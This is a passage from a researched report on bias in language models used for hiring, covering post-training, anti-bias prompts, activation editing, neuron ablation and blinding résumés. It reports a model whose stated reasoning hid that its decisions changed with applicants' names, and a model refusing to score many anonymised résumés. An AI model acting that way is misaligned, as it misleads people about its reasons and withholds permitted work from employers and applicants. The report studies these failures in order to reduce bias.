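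Covariance can also be zero when two variables have a curved relationship. Writing about charity mentions both the rich people who give and the poor people who receive, so a coordinate that reflects charity might be high at both ends of the status scale and low in the middle. If its covariance with status were zero, LEACE would leave it unchanged. A nonlinear predictor could still use a high value to infer that a person was probably not middle class.

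The hardest part may be deciding which words to neutralise. For gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues could neutralise "nurse" and leave "queen" alone, because only "queen" is female by definition. But rank is part of the meaning of both "chief executive" and "trainee", so an embedding without it would be worse at matching people to jobs. Surnames are a much better target, because they don't describe a person's work. A researcher could estimate each surname's status from the average income of people with that name, then apply LEACE to the surnames only. The results would be least reliable for rare surnames, such as the elite ones in the Chilean experiment.

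Universities fall between the two. The vector for "MIT" may reflect the wealth of its students, the difficulty of its courses and the research it produces, all of which are probably correlated with status. Erasing status from the vector would also erase some evidence of ability. The theorem from He and colleagues implies that any linear score that still used the remaining evidence would penalise some graduates for their university's rank.

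## Removing or blocking associations in current language models

Nobody can edit the vector for "MIT" in a current language model once and for all, because the model computes a new one each time from weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that it also uses for every other word. Developers and users can still intervene at five points:

| Point of intervention | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
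|---|---|---|
| Training text | The patterns from which the model learns | Links it can learn from other documents or related words |
| Post-training | How the model answers | Most associations from pretraining |
| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes for a particular text | The weights, so the association returns when the editing stops |
| Prompt | The instructions the model reads | The name and every stored association |
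| Information shown | The clues to a person's identity or status | The weights and any clues that remain |

Changing the training text comes closest to removing an association, but developers would have to know which associations to remove before paying for a full training run. The pronoun swaps in OLMo 2 reduced gender bias, but only in short experiments. Most employers can't retrain a model and can change only the prompt and the application.

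### Post-training and awareness of race

Post-training is cheaper, but it can leave stereotyped preferences largely intact. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that it can even strengthen some of them. They tested Llama 3 70B with the words "black" and "white". In explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", and in implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. They ran the same tests with negative words and words related to guilt.

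| Biased responses | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts (random pairing would give 50%) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

"Black" and "white" can refer to race or colour. To find out which meaning the smaller Llama 3 8B represented, Sun and colleagues copied its activations for these words into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. Activations from the post-trained version pointed towards colour, while those from the base model pointed slightly towards race. They suggest that the post-trained model does not represent the subject as race and so does not apply what it has learned about avoiding racial bias.

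Strengthening the smaller model's representation of race reduced the bias. Replacing its activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Training it on 431 examples in which the words referred to races lowered the share to 42.4 per cent.

The evidence that post-training increases racial bias is weaker than these figures suggest. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the post-trained 70B model gave biased pairings only 38.5 per cent of the time, which is below chance. A model that treats "black" as a colour may pair it with "guilty" because of colour symbolism, but Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased because someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. The study still shows that post-training can fail where a sensitive subject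 is only implied. That could matter for status, since a surname or a rowing club can suggest class without mentioning it.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions can prevent bias in hiring. They took 111 résumés for information technology jobs, changed the names and pronouns to suggest that the applicant was a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to several paragraphs on equal treatment.

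The gaps between groups were small with a simple prompt. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the effect of also editing the models' activations.

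| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

With Meta's details, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also favoured Black candidates, by 7 to 9 points. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the average gaps to 4 points or less. This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4. The gaps grew again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10 per cent of candidates.

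The realistic details may have exposed an existing preference as well as strengthened it. Mistral recommended interviews for 87 per cent of candidates with the simple prompt but only 40 per cent with Meta's details. When a model accepts almost everyone, a candidate's name can rarely change the result. Either way, the instructions did not keep the decisions fair.

Women also did better than men, though usually by a smaller margin. As in several other recent hiring tests, these preferences run against the usual stereotypes. They persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

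The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted a military IT specialist named Tamika Williams because her skills were "transferable", but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

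### Editing race and gender during use

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models while they read the résumés. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented decisions about people, and average its activations for each group, such as people with Black names and people with White names.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction u for race. Do the same for gender.
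3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections on u.
4. At every token and in every layer, replace the activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the two groups had average projections of 2 and 4, every activation would end up with a projection of 3. Deleting the direction would instead set the projection to 0, which would be unusual for either group. In early trials, this deletion severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

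The editing reduced the average racial gaps to less than 1 point with Meta's details. The largest average gender gap, in Mistral, fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points. Results were less consistent for individual combinations of model and instruction, one of which still had a gender gap of 5.4 points.

The race direction came from names, but editing the models with it also reduced bias when a different clue indicated race. The researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White university, such as Emory. Gemma-3 12B favoured the Black colleges by 7.6 points before editing and the other universities by about 2 points afterwards. In Mistral, a 7.6-point gap became a 1-point gap in the opposite direction.

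The editing also had side effects. Gemma-3 12B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.2 to 69.5 per cent, while the other models lost about 1 point or less. Gemma-3 12B also recommended more candidates for interviews. With Meta's details, its rates rose from 59 per cent for Black candidates and 48 per cent for White candidates to 67 per cent for both. In Mistral, both rates ended up at about 33 per cent, close to the original rate for White candidates. An employer who closes a gap in this way may therefore have to reset the hiring standard.

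### Switching off individual neurons

The directions that Karvonen and Marks edited are spread over thousands of neurons, the individual numbers that make up an activation. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) tried to find single neurons responsible for stereotypes in GPT-2 Small, an early, very small model. D'Souza ranked neurons by how much more active they were for a stereotyped word than for an opposite or unrelated one, then set the top 100 in each of three parts of the network to zero, one at a time.

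This lowered the likelihood of stereotyped completions by an average of only 0.01 to 0.03 per cent, and made them more likely in 41 to 51 per cent of cases. The paper gives the largest reduction as 0.71 per cent in its results table and 2.38 per cent in its text, but both are small.

The ranking may have picked the wrong neurons. It used ratios of activations, which can become enormous when the denominator is close to zero. One ratio exceeded 700,000, although the median ratios were between about 1 and 3. A neuron with such a high ratio doesn't necessarily have much influence on the output.

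A second experiment avoided this problem. D'Souza trained classifiers to read the activations for two sentences and identify the stereotyped one, which they did correctly 73 per cent of the time for GPT-2 and 80 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5 per cent of the neurons, chosen for their importance to the classifiers, reduced their accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza switched off the most important neurons in the models themselves, the share of cases in which the models preferred the stereotyped sentence barely fell, from 56.0 to 55.9 per cent in GPT-2 and from 58.2 to 57.7 per cent in Llama.

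D'Souza suggests that each stereotype is spread across many neurons, so the rest can carry it when a few are disabled. Each layer of a transformer also adds to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, so information from a word's starting vector can bypass a disabled neuron. This would explain why editing a whole direction in every layer worked better, but D'Souza did not test the explanation. Many of the stereotypes are insults, so the classifiers may have partly detected unpleasant words rather than the stereotypes themselves. The neurons the classifiers relied on may also not be the ones that produce stereotyped text.

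Given these results, switching off one neuron is unlikely to remove a stereotype about a class or ethnic group. An association with one famous person may be easier to find, since researchers have identified neurons for particular politicians.

### Hiding names and institutions

Blinding means removing clues to a person's identity before a human or a model judges them. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) showed how hard this is. They collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. One classifier recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test but 11.6 per cent of those it recognised, so using it to find surgeons would have worsened an existing imbalance.

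The researchers then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The gender gaps shrank and overall accuracy hardly changed, but large gaps remained in some occupations. Women still tended to do worse in occupations with fewer women. Even with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, other classifiers could still identify a person's gender 65.5 to 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

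Some of the remaining clues to gender were obvious, such as "husband" and "mother". Others could reflect the work itself, since men and women may specialise in different areas of the same occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a player's shoes can still reveal their gender. They considered it infeasible to delete every word that correlated with gender because there were so many.

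Blinding works better when the name is almost the only clue. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Female names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points on a 10-point scale. An instruction to ignore gender made little difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all the effect. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused to assess 42 per cent of the résumés when a placeholder replaced the name.

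Real applications often contain more clues. In the résumés that Keita and colleagues used, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three fifths of the gender gap in estimated salaries where their effect was clear. The rest came from descriptions such as "empathetic" or "decisive", which would remain after blinding. The German résumés from Leininger and colleagues showed that blinding also has to happen before a model rewrites an application.

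Two recent studies disagree about how much the remaining clues matter. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore. The résumés differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, and gender from the other details. Résumés suggesting Chinese or White men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women generally did worst. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points, both in side-by-side comparisons and in how often a group received the top score for a job.

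In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language. The models identified the intended ethnic background 76 per cent of the time overall, and always when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 9 to 69 per cent across models. Yet any common effect on the screening score was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

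Languages could explain part of the disagreement. In a further test by Tan and colleagues, language was the only difference between the résumés, and the version suggesting a Chinese applicant still won most often in all four models tested. The Sydney applicants also met every essential requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for bias, whereas the Singapore résumés had small weaknesses. Counting top scores treats a one-point lead the same as a twenty-point lead, so it can make small differences look important.

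Chen and Xiao found that the form of the question could create a gap in selection rates by itself. When they made models choose between two résumés, the ratio of selection rates in comparisons with Anglo versions was 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models returned a tie at least 94 per cent of the time.

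Institutions are harder to hide without losing evidence. Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding in peer review, where the reviewer has the whole paper and loses little by not knowing the university. But *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models can pick up signs of authorship that human reviewers miss. That study gave the models a few possible authors, so it doesn't show that a model would identify the author unprompted. An employer could have the model score a job applicant's work samples first and reveal the university afterwards, and only if it is relevant.

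### Knowing an association without acting on it

Caliskan and colleagues argued against deleting associations because the same statistics that carry prejudice also carry accurate information about the world. On this view, a model should retain the fact that most nurses are women but not mark down a man who applies to be one. The opposing view is that a stored association remains a risk because a new context may bring it back into use. Fuentes and Mueller share this concern because their expertise scores sometimes differed between groups when the models' answers did not.

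Deleting a language model's associations about names and race would make it worse at detecting discrimination. Suppose a researcher asks a model why employers call back applicants named Lakisha less often than equally qualified applicants named Emily. An explanation has to draw on the fact that Americans usually take Lakisha to be a Black woman's name, and on the stereotypes employers may hold. Without those associations, the model could report the gap but not explain it.

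The researcher then asks the same model to screen applications from both women. The associations are no longer useful for this task, but they are still in the model's weights, and the earlier discussion of race may still be in its context. The researcher could tell the model to ignore the names, but in the hiring experiments, adding a company description was enough to make such instructions fail. The associations could therefore affect the screening, though stored associations do not always affect decisions. Gemini and Claude, for example, readily linked elite Chilean surnames with status, yet scored detailed applications almost identically whatever the surname.

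Both sides are partly right, and the two tasks can use different settings. The researcher could run them in separate sessions, leaving the model unedited for the first, then hiding the names and editing the activations for the second. This keeps the knowledge available for the first task without relying on the model not to use it in the second. Karvonen and Marks similarly aim to block the influence of race and gender on decisions without erasing everything the model knows about either. Anyone using this approach would still need to repeat the matched comparison with the employer's real prompt. People who use commercial models usually cannot edit activations, so hiding information is the more dependable choice for them.

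Status would be harder to edit than race or gender, for the same reasons as in word embeddings. Moving every applicant to the midpoint of a direction based on occupations could make a consultant look more like a trainee. A direction based on surnames would be safer. The Chilean applications would be a good test of it, if the models first showed a preference that needed removing.
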